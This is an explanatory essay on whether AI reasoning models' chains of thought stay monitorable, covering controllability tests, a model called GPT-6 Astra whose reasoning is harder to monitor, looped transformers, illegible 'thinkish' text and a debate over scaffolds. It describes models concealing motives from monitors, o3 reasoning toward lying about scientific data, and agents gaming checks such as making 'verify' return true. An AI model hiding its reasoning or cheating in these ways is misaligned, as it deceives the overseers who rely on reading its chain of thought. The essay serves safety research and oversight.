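OpenAI tested this in March 2026 with more than 13,000 tasks, described in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Each task pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words relevant to the problem. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

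Thirteen models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They usually understood the instruction, since many noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it and kept doing so. Larger models had somewhat more control. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced control, and reinforcement learning cut the score of one open 7-billion-parameter model to less than a tenth of its original value. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly.

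OpenAI describes the test as a practical substitute for the question that matters, which is whether a model can conceal a motive. Writing in lowercase is a very different task, and a model that is bad at it might still be good at concealment. OpenAI also said it didn't know why control was so poor or whether this would last.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card also reports lower monitorability at most output lengths for monitors that see everything, including the model's actions.

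The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's figures on control, meaning how often a model follows an instruction about its reasoning. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the rate was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. AISI's own version of the test gave 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. The two tests clearly differ in difficulty, but both show a large increase from Sol to Astra. AISI also found that control still falls considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

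AISI then measured how much Astra can do without writing any reasoning. It estimated how long a person would need for competition mathematics problems that the model solves half the time. This was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. The result also may not carry over to programming. But if even part of the increase over Sol is real, a model may no longer need written reasoning for a decision as simple as making "verify" return true, and an inspector would then find no trace of that decision in the chain.

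The change is easy to overstate. OpenAI says the evidence that Astra could avoid detection comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require long written reasoning should still leave readable traces. AISI makes no claim about Astra's overall monitorability, because it had limited time and couldn't test the model on longer tasks with tools.

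The cause of the decline is disputed. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, who attributes it to a jump in intelligence rather than to direct pressure on the chain of thought or changes in the model's architecture. The post questions whether this is the whole explanation. The decline is larger than earlier trends would predict, and it is concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as tests of destructive actions. In OpenAI's March results, more reinforcement learning had reduced control, which makes the increase in control harder to explain.

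One possible cause is a design called a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through some of the same layers several times before it writes a token. If a network has 100 layers and runs half of them four times, it performs 250 steps of computation per token instead of 100, and none of the extra steps appear in the text. OpenAI says Astra's use of this technique had little effect on monitorability. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reports that several safety experts were worried less about Astra than about the precedent. If other companies adopt the technique and extend it, models might eventually reason without leaving anything a person can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the article, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

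A standard would need a measurement that doesn't depend on trusting a company's description of its model. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. The measure also matters for scaffolds, because a program that splits a task into many short calls can record what passes between the calls but not what happens inside the network during them.

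### Do strange words mean anything?

Some chains of thought contain text that looks like nonsense. The essay *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes a passage that o3 wrote as it decided to lie about scientific data: "We can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The passage comes from a paper that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published with OpenAI in September 2025.

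An inspector can skip such words if they are filler, but may miss the reason for the model's choice if they carry meaning for the model. Researchers argued about this under the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours*. One, who had worked on the o3 paper, argued that reinforcement learning on outcomes makes a model's words drift from their ordinary meanings unless the developer prevents it. The unusual terms were more common on science questions than in safety tests, so they aren't just a reaction to being tested. The long repetitions seemed to come almost entirely from safety training that OpenAI applied later.

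Critics replied that o3 is an outlier. In their experience, models from many other developers, including some that are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning, write fairly ordinary English. They suspected that something particular to OpenAI's training caused o3's strange chains. They also asked what evidence could count against the theory of drift, since its defender treated strange chains as support and attributed readable ones to countermeasures the developers might have used.

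DeepSeek-R1 provides evidence both for and against the theory of drift. Its forerunner, R1-Zero, mixed languages and produced text that was hard to read, which fits the theory, and DeepSeek added further training to correct this. One experiment then found a good deal of illegible text in R1 as well. When a critic repeated the experiment with a different company hosting the model, the text was much more readable and the answers were more accurate, so a hosting fault may have caused part of the original result.

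The two sides agreed that the repetitions probably don't help the model, but they still disagreed about the odd terms. Reading more examples is unlikely to settle that. A better test would be to replace the terms with plain paraphrases, or delete them, and let the model continue. If its accuracy stays the same after a deletion, the words were probably filler. If it falls after a deletion but not after a paraphrase, the words had a meaning that people can learn.

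AISI's description of Astra falls between the two positions. Astra's reasoning is more compressed than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and unclear phrases have become more frequent. AISI could still generally follow the reasoning, and it expects that some of the unclear phrases would make sense with more context. In Baker and colleagues' terms, those phrases are a problem of legibility, which a better-informed monitor could overcome.

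### Plain models in a scaffold or one trained reasoner?

The forum post *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, written in late 2024, argues that scaffolds are easier to oversee, provided that the model inside them has not been trained with reinforcement learning to get better at solving hard problems. Such a model has learned to predict human text and to be helpful, and according to the post it has little reason to plan ahead or deceive strategically. When a program combines many calls to it, each call is simple, and people can read what passes between them. But a model rewarded for final results will write whatever helps it reach them, which might include text with a meaning that only the model can use.

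A machine-learning researcher disagreed in the replies. For any given level of ability, the researcher preferred a weaker network that reasons at length in text to a stronger one that doesn't need to, because more of the work is then in words that people can read. The researcher thought hidden meanings were manageable. A developer could occasionally paraphrase the chain, which would destroy most codes, or have a separate model write the user's answer, so that the reasoning model would have no incentive to make its thoughts look acceptable. Someone else objected that the readable chain is only a projection of the network's reasoning, which stays hidden either way.

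Part of the disagreement was about terms. The post's author pointed out that *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* concerns two separate choices: whether outside software combines many calls to a model, and whether developers trained that model with reinforcement learning. The author and the commenter both preferred systems with readable intermediate steps to a single opaque model. The author also rejected the commenter's starting point, arguing that developers should first avoid dangerous levels of ability and only then ask which design is most transparent.

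The remaining disagreement was factual. The commenter believed that a system without reinforcement learning would need a much more capable network to get the same results, and that this network would do more of its reasoning where an inspector could not see it. The post's author thought simple models in a scaffold would be safer and saw no need for reinforcement learning.

Later evidence has gone partly against both the post and the commenter. Baker and colleagues found that an agent rewarded only for outcomes revealed almost all its cheating in its reasoning, at least when the exploits were simple, although the post had predicted that nobody could trust such chains. OpenAI's comparison of model sizes supports the commenter's preference for small networks that write more, but reinforcement learning hasn't kept networks weak. By OpenAI's account, Astra became harder to monitor even though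 its reasoning was under no direct pressure, and AISI's results suggest that it can do far more without writing than its predecessor could.

None of these studies tests a scaffold of plain models, because all their models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The scaffolds that did well in programming contests and on ARC puzzles also used reasoning models. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare a scaffold of plain models with a single reasoning model that solves the same tasks equally often, using the same monitor to read the records of both.
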